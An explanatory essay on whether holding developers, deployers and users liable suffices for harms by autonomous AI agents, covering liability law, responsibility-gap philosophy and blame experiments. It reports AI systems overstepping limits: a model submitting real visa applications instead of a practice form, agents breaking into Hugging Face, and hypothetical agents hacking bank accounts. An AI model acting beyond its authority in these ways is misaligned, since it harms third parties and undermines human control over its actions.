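# Whether Holding People Accountable Is Enough When AI Systems Act on Their Own

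## The claim that people can answer for whatever an AI system does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools or other systems, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and carry out financial transactions. When an agent causes harm, the usual view is that someone behind it must answer for it: the developer who built or trained the agent, the deployer who put it to work in a particular setting, or the user who gave it instructions. Lawyers, officials and philosophers disagree about whether this is enough when the system chooses the actions instead of a person.

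An invented case shows who the possible defendants are. A landlord subscribes to a property-management service that includes an AI agent, and tells the agent to recover last year's unpaid rent. The agent looks for a tenant who has moved away, but mistakenly identifies another woman with the same name, whom the landlord has never met, and reports her to a credit bureau for the debt. Two weeks later a bank refuses her a mortgage, and she loses the house she was about to buy.

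The landlord is the user, the property-management firm is the deployer, and the developer is the company that trained the model inside the agent. Each has a defence. The landlord asked only for money that tenants really owed. The firm sold a service that had worked for its other customers. The developer made a general-purpose model and had never heard of the landlord. The three can settle by contract which of them bears such losses, but a Solicitors Journal survey of the law on AI agents points out that contracts are of little use to a victim who is not a party to them. It is also not clear which of the three is liable under American law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for the damage a rogue agent does, or on how careful its maker has to be.

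### Delegated autonomy

The landlord set a goal and gave the system access, and the system chose the actions. This arrangement is delegated autonomy, and three of its features create problems for the law.

An agent's output is hard to predict, even for the company that built the agent. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's live website, found the real form and submitted it. In May and August 2026 it submitted 20 visa applications this way, all of them incomplete, and the department processed none. The task was dull and the instruction was harmless, and nobody had asked the model to submit a real form.

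Working out afterwards why an agent acted as it did can be just as hard. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interviewed in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), describes a person handing a task to one agent, which splits it among thousands of subagents. By the end no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Even with a single agent, a victim may be unable to tell whether the harm came from careless development or from an error that even a good system sometimes makes. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) treats this difficulty as central to the problem of proof. The woman who lost her house would need to know why the agent chose her record over the tenant's, which even the developer may not know.

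Users also have limited control. The landlord can word the instruction more carefully, withhold access to the credit bureau, or switch the agent off, but he cannot retrain the model and probably cannot judge how often it confuses two people. Herbosch would let a user's responsibility grow with the user's ability to make an informed choice. A doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate and relies on it anyway would bear much more responsibility than the owner of a self-driving car.

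### The human accountability view

According to the human accountability view, rules and liability for people and companies are enough to govern AI harms. Its strongest version rests on three arguments.

One is about who can be a defendant. In most jurisdictions, only a legal person, meaning a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises, can owe duties, face a lawsuit or pay damages. AI agents have no legal personality and own nothing, so a judgment against one would be worth nothing to the woman in the example. Some scholars propose to change this, but until the law changes, only the people and firms around an agent can be held liable.

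Another argument is that people made choices at every stage, from training the model to selling it and connecting it to a credit bureau. Developers choose the training data, the design and the safeguards, and they can spread the cost of safety across all their customers through the price. Economists who study law call the party in this position the least cost avoider, and Herbosch treats this position as the main reason to make developers ultimately accountable. On this reasoning, unpredictability is a weak excuse, because a company that knowingly releases an unpredictable product has made a decision it can answer for.

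The third argument is that judges have dealt for centuries with dangerous things and with subordinates, from animals to employees, that act on their own judgement. Railways helped to shape the modern ideas of foreseeability and reasonable care, and mass manufacture gave rise to product liability. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* [1971], an English court treated a contract made through a car park's ticket machine as one between the driver and the operator. According to the Solicitors Journal, courts in this and later cases have consistently looked past the machine to the people behind it, though the journal notes no known judgment directly about a modern AI agent.

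New York City's chatbot for small businesses supports the claim that people can answer for whatever an AI system does. Launched in 2024, it told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written code to produce those answers, but the city is clearly the one to answer for them, however unpredictable they were. Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain would treat such a system as medieval English law treated an ordinary dog, whose owner had to pay for the damage it did. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether some person or organisation can answer for them. They compare dangerous systems with an owner, such as software that ranks emergency patients, to pit bulls, and harmless ones without an owner, such as an open model that thousands of people have copied and altered, to foxes.

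Their fourth animal is the wolf, which stands for a dangerous system that nobody controls. Here the history offers limited support for the human accountability view, because the medieval English killed wolves rather than suing anyone over them.

The scholar Herbosch argued in December 2025 that negligence law and product liability could cope with the AI agents of that time, with targeted adjustments. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English legal practitioners and academics, reached a broadly similar conclusion in July 2026. Herbosch allows that more capable agents may require the law to consider the agent's own behaviour.

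US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the view more bluntly in September 2026, just after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on AI companies to slow down and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that they could discuss safety with one another. Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He described the companies as asking for an exemption from liability. OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms, but the waiver Amodei requested would not affect an injured third party's claim. A week later Bessent said that humans and not AI are responsible for the technology's risks, and that a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company, Hugging Face, was the "responsibility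 of the OpenAI management". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) also quotes his reply to the call for a slowdown, that the labs "can slow down any time they want to."

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, took the same view. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies. In a post quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, he told them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them at the end of the month.

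### A weak claim and a strong one

These statements conflate two claims. The weak claim is that some person or company should always be answerable for what an AI agent does. The strong claim is that nothing else is needed.

People who agree on little else support the weak claim. Sacks endorsed a post in which Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that large AI companies carry product liability and could face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe technology. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo, who does not like Sacks, agrees that liability is a key issue. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, also agrees, and would both hold the companies liable and regulate them.

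But the weak claim is about what ought to be the case, and current law may fall short of it. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from the law professor Gabriel Weil that an agent might do what would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Someone who accepts the weak claim therefore has a reason to change the law. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers liable for failing to reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan goes further and would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

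Hardly anyone defends the strong claim without reservations. Sacks himself would accept some transparency standards and audits if the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese article relaying Bloomberg's account of an interview with him. Bessent's testimony comes closer to an unreserved defense, but the administration's own AI task force announced on 9 October that companies must disclose incidents immediately, which already goes beyond a duty to pay.

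### Liability after harm, regulation before it

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. It takes effect after something has gone wrong, but the prospect of it can change what a company does beforehand. Suppose an identity check would cost the property-management firm $50,000 a year and prevent ten mistakes like the one above, each costing its victim $20,000. If the firm expects to compensate all ten victims, for a total of $200,000, it buys the check. If it expects only one of them to sue and win, for $20,000, it doesn't.

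Regulation sets conditions in advance, and an authority can enforce them before anybody is hurt. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would both put a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching their obligations under the AI Act.

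Both the Senate draft and the European fines are aimed at companies. The dispute of September 2026 was therefore largely among people who hold the human accountability view, between those who want companies to pay for harm afterwards and those who also want them to comply with rules beforehand. Only a rule addressed to the AI system itself falls outside this view.

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, before the present administration took office, Hawley asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus, a witness, replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and Hawley answered that the threat of it is a powerful tool. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the exchange and argues that AI should have both liability and regulation because commercial aviation needs both. Hawley had a point, since the threat of a lawsuit works as soon as a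 company believes it. But a company will believe it only if it knows roughly what a court would do, and nobody yet knows that for AI agents. The aviation comparison shows that liability and regulation can coexist, but not how much each contributed to safety.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who wants AI companies to be subject to ordinary law, gives examples of how lawsuits and regulation interact. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she recalls that lawsuits forced drug makers to disclose risks that regulators had missed, and that product liability cases revealed information that led to rules on seat belts and labelling. She too wants new safety laws in addition to existing ones.

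### Four tests

Accountability has several jobs to do, and an arrangement can succeed at one and fail at another. Four questions keep them apart.

A court may order the property-management firm to pay even if no one there did anything wrong. That can be a sensible way to decide who bears the loss, but it does not justify condemning the firm's engineers, let alone imprisoning them. It is fair to blame someone only if they knew, or should have known, about the problem and could have acted differently.

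To be compensated, the woman who lost her house needs a defendant she can identify, a claim she can afford to prove, and someone with the money to pay her. She may not care whose fault the loss was.

Liability may not lead the right parties to take enough care. Making the landlord pay may persuade him to read the agent's reports, but the developer is the one who can change the model. More liability is also not always better. Herbosch points out that early AI products can later benefit people who never bought them. The developer cannot charge for those benefits, so heavy liability at the start may hold back tools that society would want.

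Damages can more or less make up for a lost mortgage but not for a death, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no one left to sue. This is a problem for Bessent, who cited talk of a 10 per cent chance of an "extinction-level event" as a reason to keep the labs liable. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had warned of a "low" chance, 10 per cent at most, that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. No court would award damages after that. Liability could help only by deterring companies or their backers in advance. Teachout thinks it would, because investors will not fund a product that carries too much liability. But this deterrent is limited because a company cannot lose more than it has, however large the harm. Sacks may see less of a problem because he puts the danger lower: "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers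 to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Anyone who takes Hubinger's upper figure seriously has much less reason to rely on lawsuits alone.

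## Whether anyone can fairly be blamed

Blaming the landlord or an engineer at the developer for the lost house means claiming that that person did wrong and deserves resentment or even punishment. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone can deserve that when a machine chose the harmful action. Sometimes someone seems to deserve blame for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

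### The argument from control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term in its title. Its argument starts with a condition most people would accept, that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between different actions.

This condition is easy to apply to an ordinary machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows the instructions can predict the result and is responsible for it. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because no user could have expected it.

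Matthias's next premise is that a machine that learns in use takes control away from both of them. Suppose, for example, that a lift in an office tower tracks how people move around the building and adjusts itself by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer did not write the rule the lift was following, because the lift had derived it from the passengers' movements. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such mistakes before the sale, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

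If nobody could foresee or prevent the wait, nobody deserves blame for it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which is unrealistic, or face harms that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot cover.

The weakest step in Matthias's argument concerns foresight. A manufacturer that cannot predict what a particular lift will do may still know how often lifts of that type go wrong. Matthias dismisses this knowledge in a footnote because statistics cannot guarantee that an error won't happen. But blame does not require certainty: a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and hits an oncoming car is to blame, even though they did not know it was coming. In another footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning, which already bases the blame on the decision to sell the lift rather than on what it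 did.

### A war crime without a criminal

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, made a similar argument about war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken its target, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who could be put on trial for the aircraft's attack.

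The programmers are to blame only if they were careless. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and a system that learns from experience can make choices that they neither intended nor predicted. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer sent the weapon into battle, but the officer's orders did not determine whom it would attack. Nobody can really punish a machine that does not suffer, and Sparrow doubts that any machine ever will. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

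The officer is the hardest to excuse. Sparrow concedes that if the weapon is merely unpredictable, the officer is responsible for the deaths, just as an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target. The officer escapes blame only if the weapon really chooses its own targets, and Sparrow admits that the sense in which it could choose otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious".

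This concession matters outside war. The landlord's agent confused two women with the same name, a mistake more like a stray shell than a decision to kill prisoners. Sparrow's argument does little to excuse the landlord or the property-management firm unless the agent's choices were its own in some stronger sense, which nobody has shown.

### People who want to punish and find no one

Matthias treated blame and legal liability largely as one problem, but Danaher's 2016 paper *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* separates them. Danaher argues that it is fairly easy to compensate victims of robots, because the law can make a company pay without proof that it could have foreseen the harm, or a public insurance fund can pay. It is much harder to satisfy people who want someone punished.

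Danaher's argument starts from people's tendency to look for a culprit when they suffer harm. Experiments suggest that they want punishment to match what the culprit deserves, even when they claim to care more about deterrence. As robots do more of the world's work, they will cause more of its harm, and people will look for culprits among the robots and their makers. But in many cases neither will deserve punishment. Robots probably lack the beliefs, intentions and moral understanding that guilt requires. Their makers deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, and ordinary carelessness is not enough. Because large teams build these machines, each person also bears only a small share of any blame that remains.

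Danaher argues that it would be unfair to call it reckless to build any autonomous machine that might hurt someone, because society does not treat the makers of other useful devices that way. Fining the company may not satisfy people, since after the 2008 financial crisis they wanted individual bankers punished as well as banks fined.

A strict believer in deserved punishment could answer that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this but sees a danger that people who want someone to punish will settle for a person who doesn't deserve it.

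### Four gaps, and what money can do about them

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias and Sparrow described only one of at least four gaps, the gap in culpability. They also doubt that learning machines created that gap. A large bureaucracy can do harm that no single official could have prevented. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it predates AI. AI adds more contributors and makes the result of their combined work harder to understand.

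| Form of responsibility | What it involves | How AI can open a gap | What damages can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing | Everyone involved in a car crash has a genuine excuse, because nobody could have predicted it | Compensate the victim, without showing that anyone deserves blame |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor cannot explain a diagnosis that relies on an AI system | Very little |
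| Public accountability | Officials explaining their decisions to the public | A private supplier will not disclose how a government's software works | Very little, although a lawsuit may force disclosure |
| Active responsibility | Recognising and acting on a duty to prevent harm | Engineers or managers think only about the technical benefits | Give companies a financial reason to take care |

Damages help most with the problem of culpability, because blaming someone is often a step towards making them pay. But paying damages to the woman who lost her house cannot establish that anyone wronged her.

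Payments are even less useful to someone who wants an explanation. A firm that settles her claim quickly may never have to find out why the agent chose her record. The lawsuits that forced drug makers to disclose risks suggest that a trial can help, though through the evidence rather than the payment.

Liability only partly supports active responsibility. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to look for dangers in advance, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that rich companies can afford to pay, and that courts rarely punish risky behaviour that has not yet caused provable harm. An engineer who notices that the agent often confuses people with the same name may be the only person able to act before anyone sues. Whether the engineer speaks up depends partly on professional habits that liability influences only indirectly.

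### Blaming the decision to deploy

Several philosophers deny that there is a gap even in culpability, partly because somebody chose to use the system. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. They hold the driver responsible despite the loss of control, because the driver knew that a seizure was possible and decided to drive anyway. They say the same of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and of someone who travels in a self-driving car. Both know, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen, even if they cannot say when or where.

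This reply is an objection to the premise that blame requires control over the machine when it does the harm. If the epilepsy example is right, control over an earlier decision is enough, and so is knowledge of a risk. Sparrow also compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently of their commanders but are too young to be blamed, and concluded that nobody is responsible when they kill civilians. But Lauwaert and Oimann expect most people to blame the officer who gave the child a gun.

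Another version of this reply keeps the control premise but uses a broader idea of control. An officer who is free to hold a weapon back decides whether it will harm anyone, even if the weapon picks the target. That could be enough control for blame, provided the officer had a real choice and knew what the weapon might do.

But the epilepsy example is persuasive partly because the driver took an unreasonable risk. Suppose instead that someone uses a self-driving car because it drives more safely than they would, knowing that it might still hit a cyclist. If it does, they can be asked to justify their decision, but they have a good justification. People who knowingly take a risk are answerable for it, but they deserve blame only if they should not have taken it.

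Part of the premise about foresight also holds. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm. The main things that can go wrong with a car or a weapon are easy to list, but an agent with access to email, a browser and a bank account can do harm in many more ways. Few people would have listed visa applications among the risks of asking a model to fill in a practice form, although many might have predicted that the model would eventually do something real by mistake. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it, and the argument for blaming the user is much weaker if the harm was foreseeable only under the broadest description.

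Kiener (2024) goes further than Lauwaert and Oimann and argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. That contradicts Matthias's conclusion that nobody is responsible. Danaher's worry about dilution remains, because twenty people may each deserve a little blame for a death without any of them deserving the punishment the family wants.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

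A company could also agree beforehand to answer for whatever its machines do. Military commanders already take responsibility for the misdeeds of their troops, and Danaher considers extending this model to the senior managers of companies that release autonomous robots. Blaming the managers would be fairer because they would know the rule before they entered the business, and they would have a reason to build in an off switch. Danaher thinks this might close the retribution gap, but warns that such rules can clash with people's intuitions.

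This proposal makes accepting a role, rather than having control over the act, the standard for responsibility. It does not dispute that the managers lacked control. The new standard works well for compensation. If a manager promises to pay for any injury that a robot causes, the manager owes the money when somebody gets hurt, but has not necessarily done anything wrong. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish the duties that come with a role from moral responsibility for an outcome, and they regard punishing people merely for holding the role as scapegoating. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would blame a manager who knew that a vehicle was too unpredictable for public roads and released it anyway. But the reason for that blame is what the manager knew and did, and the promise adds little to it.

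Tigard (2020) thinks there is no responsibility gap to repair. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* criticises both the pessimists who want to scale back or halt AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume that the technology has created one. Tigard rejects the inference from a machine's independence to a failure of human responsibility. An everyday example gives this view some support. A restaurant manager who could not have prevented a waiter's rudeness still owes the customer an apology. But it would be strange to punish the manager for the rudeness. Even if people can always answer for machines as the manager answers for the waiter, the retribution gap could remain.

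### Accidents that are nobody's fault

Perhaps we need not worry when no one can be blamed for a harm. Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper care, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller, whose 2016 paper Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss at length, argued that the same can hold for AI. In their view, a harm that is no one's fault is acceptable if the technology reduces risk overall, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as engineers can manage.

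This challenges none of Matthias's premises but denies that the conclusion is a threat. Matthias can't easily object, because he accepts that nobody is responsible when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and that society bears the loss. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, also find that much of the dispute about AI corresponds to older disputes about responsibility. Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some of these gaps are welcome.

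The comparison with bridges depends on knowing what proper care is. Engineers have long experience of building bridges, and a court can check whether they followed accepted practice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what proper care is for AI, so Simpson and Müller assume an answer to the question in dispute. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry about letting engineers set their own standard, and note that courts have become less willing to let doctors set theirs in malpractice cases.

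Lauwaert and Oimann add that other things can serve the purposes of blame. A programmer may be able to prevent the next accident by fixing the system, without anyone being punished, and a funeral also affirms the victim's dignity. The point about prevention is a good one when a fix exists, though the programmer needs some reason to look for it. The point about dignity is less convincing. Mourners usually want to hear from the people who caused the death too, and a funeral does nothing for victims who survive, such as the woman who lost her house.

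Someone who deploys a learning machine despite a serious known risk, without a good reason, can deserve blame for doing so. The claim that nobody is ever to blame for what such a machine does is therefore too strong. The responsibility gap covers only a smaller set of cases, in which everyone took reasonable care or nobody could have foreseen the harm. Blaming anyone in those cases would be unfair, but the human accountability view still allows compensation for the people harmed.

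### The moral crumple zone

The opposite mistake is to blame someone who could hardly have prevented the harm. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Here the person takes the damage, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

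The person blamed is usually whoever was nearest to the system when it failed. Firms and regulators often try to avoid a responsibility gap by keeping a human in the loop to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. Porter and colleagues warn that this person can end up with an unfair share of the blame for failures they had little knowledge of or little power to prevent. The concern has come up in medicine, defence and driving. For example, after an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the legal process centred on the operator inside.

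Porter and colleagues use the invented example of a fatal collision between an autonomous ship and a crewed one. Salt has degraded the autonomous ship's sensors, and several people's omissions each helped cause the crash. Someone who asks only who was closest to the collision will find one of them and miss the others. Porter and colleagues stress that causing a harm is not the same as deserving blame for it.

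A person assigned to approve an AI system's decisions may also be unable to check them. Sparrow expected that weapons would one day act faster than a person could react, and that armies would then have a strong incentive to remove human approval. Matthias pointed out that a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist is useful precisely because no expert is available to check it. In such cases, having a person sign off on each decision gives people someone to blame but does little to prevent mistakes.

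Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would deal with this when the system is designed. They want every significant action of a system to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can and cannot do, knows they will have to answer for it, and is capable of doing so. This condition, which they call tracing, is part of what they mean by meaningful human control. A supervisor with two seconds to react would not meet it, whatever the job description said. A company also has to follow this rule when it builds and staffs a system, before any harm occurs.

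### Whom people blame in experiments

Psychologists can test Danaher's prediction that people will look for culprits among machines and their makers. Danaher cites studies in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. In another study, people considered robots less responsible when they looked less human. These findings worry Danaher because a company could escape blame it deserves by designing a robot that attracts the blame instead.

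*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. In the first, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI system to make money. The system does so by hacking into bank accounts, which the user never suggested. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the system an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. They also rated the system as better able to foresee the outcome, by 68 to 38.

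The next two experiments varied who made which decision, and the third swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instructions and the human carried them out.

| Scenario | Average blame for the human | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
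| AI tells human to hack bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

People mostly blamed whoever decided on the crime. They also blamed a human more than an AI for the same decision. When each chose to hack without being told to, blame was 94 for the human and 74 for the AI. People blamed an AI that only asked for money about half as much as a human who did the same.

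These results support part of Danaher's argument, since people blamed the machine a good deal. They also suggest that many people will find someone or something to blame, even if philosophers think they have chosen wrongly. But rating blame on a scale is different from wanting to punish, and Carro and Lagnado did not ask whether blaming software would satisfy anyone.

The experiments do not directly test the moral crumple zone, because the user set a goal and was not there to catch the system's mistakes. Driving is a closer match. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. But Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the humans less than the systems. People do not seem generally inclined to excuse either machines or humans, and much depends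 on what each did wrong.

Blame also depends on how an experimenter describes the machine. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Most agents are made of several parts, so if jurors react the same way, a defendant could benefit from describing an agent as separate parts.

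The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer knew from testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and rated it about the same in both versions. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. Carro and Lagnado take these results as a sign that people still want to hold developers responsible when an AI system acts on its own. But the developer behaved badly in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also blame a developer that had tested carefully and still could not have predicted the hacking, which is the kind of case Matthias had in mind.

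## Negligence and the duty to take care

A developer that tested its system carefully and still could not have predicted the hacking would probably owe the victims nothing in negligence. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The defendant doesn't need to have had a guilty mind, so people can be negligent without deserving much blame. But a court still has to find something that a person or company did wrong, which is harder when an AI agent chose the harmful action.

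The most detailed guidance on English law is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 130-page legal statement of 7 July 2026, which does not bind the courts. The taskforce found "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not cover AI failures, although, as the Law Gazette reported, it knew of no case that had applied negligence this way.

### Who owes a duty of care

A radiologist who reads a scan owes the patient a duty of care, whether or not they use AI. The company that built the radiologist's software may owe the patient one too. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thought this possible if the company knew, or should have known, that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice.

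General-purpose models have so many uses that a claimant may be unable to show that the developer should have foreseen the harmful one. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce considers careless users and the developers of narrow applications more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. It considers developers of general-purpose models usually less likely to be liable when the harm comes from an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use.

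This ranking fits badly with the argument for holding the least cost avoider liable, since that is often the developer and not the user. A&O Shearman describes the companies in between as a "squeezed middle", because they may have to compensate customers without being able to recover the money from the model's supplier.

Developers of general-purpose AI systems can still face claims over uses they plainly expected. In *Raine v OpenAI*, a pending Californian case, the claimants allege that ChatGPT encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had a duty to build in protections for vulnerable people. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. The company can dispute whether its precautions were inadequate, but it can hardly argue that it did not foresee this use, because chatbots are built for conversation.

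In England, the woman who lost her house would also have to show a special relationship in which the defendant took on responsibility towards her. English law requires this for purely financial loss, as HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains. The landlord had never met her, and neither company had promised her anything. She might do better to sue over the false report in defamation, which has its own rules.

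### How much care is enough

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. Failing to take a precaution is careless when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a firm runs an agent that has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing other people a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. A check that costs $60,000 a year would cut the chance to 1 per cent and the expected loss to $100,000. The check reduces the expected loss by more than it costs, so a firm that omits it is negligent.

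A firm that buys the check has taken reasonable care. If the loss happens anyway, the firm owes nothing, even if it knew about the 1 per cent risk, so the victims bear the remaining $100,000 of expected loss. A second check at the same price that cut the risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent would save only $50,000, so the firm need not buy it. The formula covers only how carefully the firm runs its agent, not how much the firm uses it.

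Courts rarely do the calculation, but they weigh the likelihood and seriousness of a harm against the burden of preventing it. With an autonomous system, the likelihood is often the hardest of these to establish. In the example, the outcome depends on whether the check removes more than 0.6 percentage points of risk, the point at which its benefit equals its cost. A firm with one agent could run it for decades without finding out, while a developer with thousands of customers has a better chance of knowing.

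Much of the argument in court is therefore likely to be about testing. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that when a system has learned its behaviour rather than being programmed directly, the taskforce expects courts to examine the data that went into it and the tests of its output. Courts will also ask whether the defendant took reasonable steps to choose a model and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. A professional can also be careless by not using AI. The taskforce's example is a radiologist who ignores a system that could have detected a cancer.

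The taskforce thought that professionals who fail to oversee an AI system's output were likely to be negligent, but in its January 2026 draft it conceded that an unpredictable system is hard to monitor. HSF Kramer reports that the taskforce expected courts to limit how much monitoring they require in some cases, and in others to find that the professional should not have used AI. The second response seems better when nobody can supervise the system and a mistake would be grave, because under the first a firm could reduce its duty by choosing a system it cannot monitor.

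### Proving that the breach caused the loss

Suppose the firm skips the $60,000 check and the $10 million loss occurs. The firm was careless, but the victims must also show that the check would probably have prevented the loss, which lawyers call the "but for" test. The check would have halved the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, so if the victims have no other evidence, the chance that it would have prevented this particular loss is 50 per cent. Civil courts require more than 50 per cent, so the victims lose. If the check would have cut the risk to 0.9 per cent, the chance would be 55 per cent and they could recover the whole $10 million.

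The victims therefore need evidence about what happened in their own case. This evidence is often missing when an agent made the decisions, sometimes because the defendant was careless. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*, a 2010 case about hearing loss, the employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships, so the English Court of Appeal judged the claimant's evidence generously. The taskforce suggests that courts could do the same for a victim if a developer should have recorded an agent's inputs and did not.

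Experts can also run experiments, such as the simulations A&O Shearman mentions, which compare different inputs or safeguards. An agent is easier to test this way than an employee because an expert can run the same task a thousand times with the check and a thousand times without it. But this works only if someone has kept the same version of the model and can recreate the websites and accounts it was using. The result may also be another statistic. If 20 runs go wrong without the check and 10 go wrong with it, the chance that the check would have prevented a particular victim's harm is still only 50 per cent.

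English law has a more generous rule for cases where scientific evidence cannot establish what caused the harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed the cancer mesothelioma after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. Under that rule, the victims in the example would win because skipping the check doubled the risk. But courts have not applied the rule outside personal injury.

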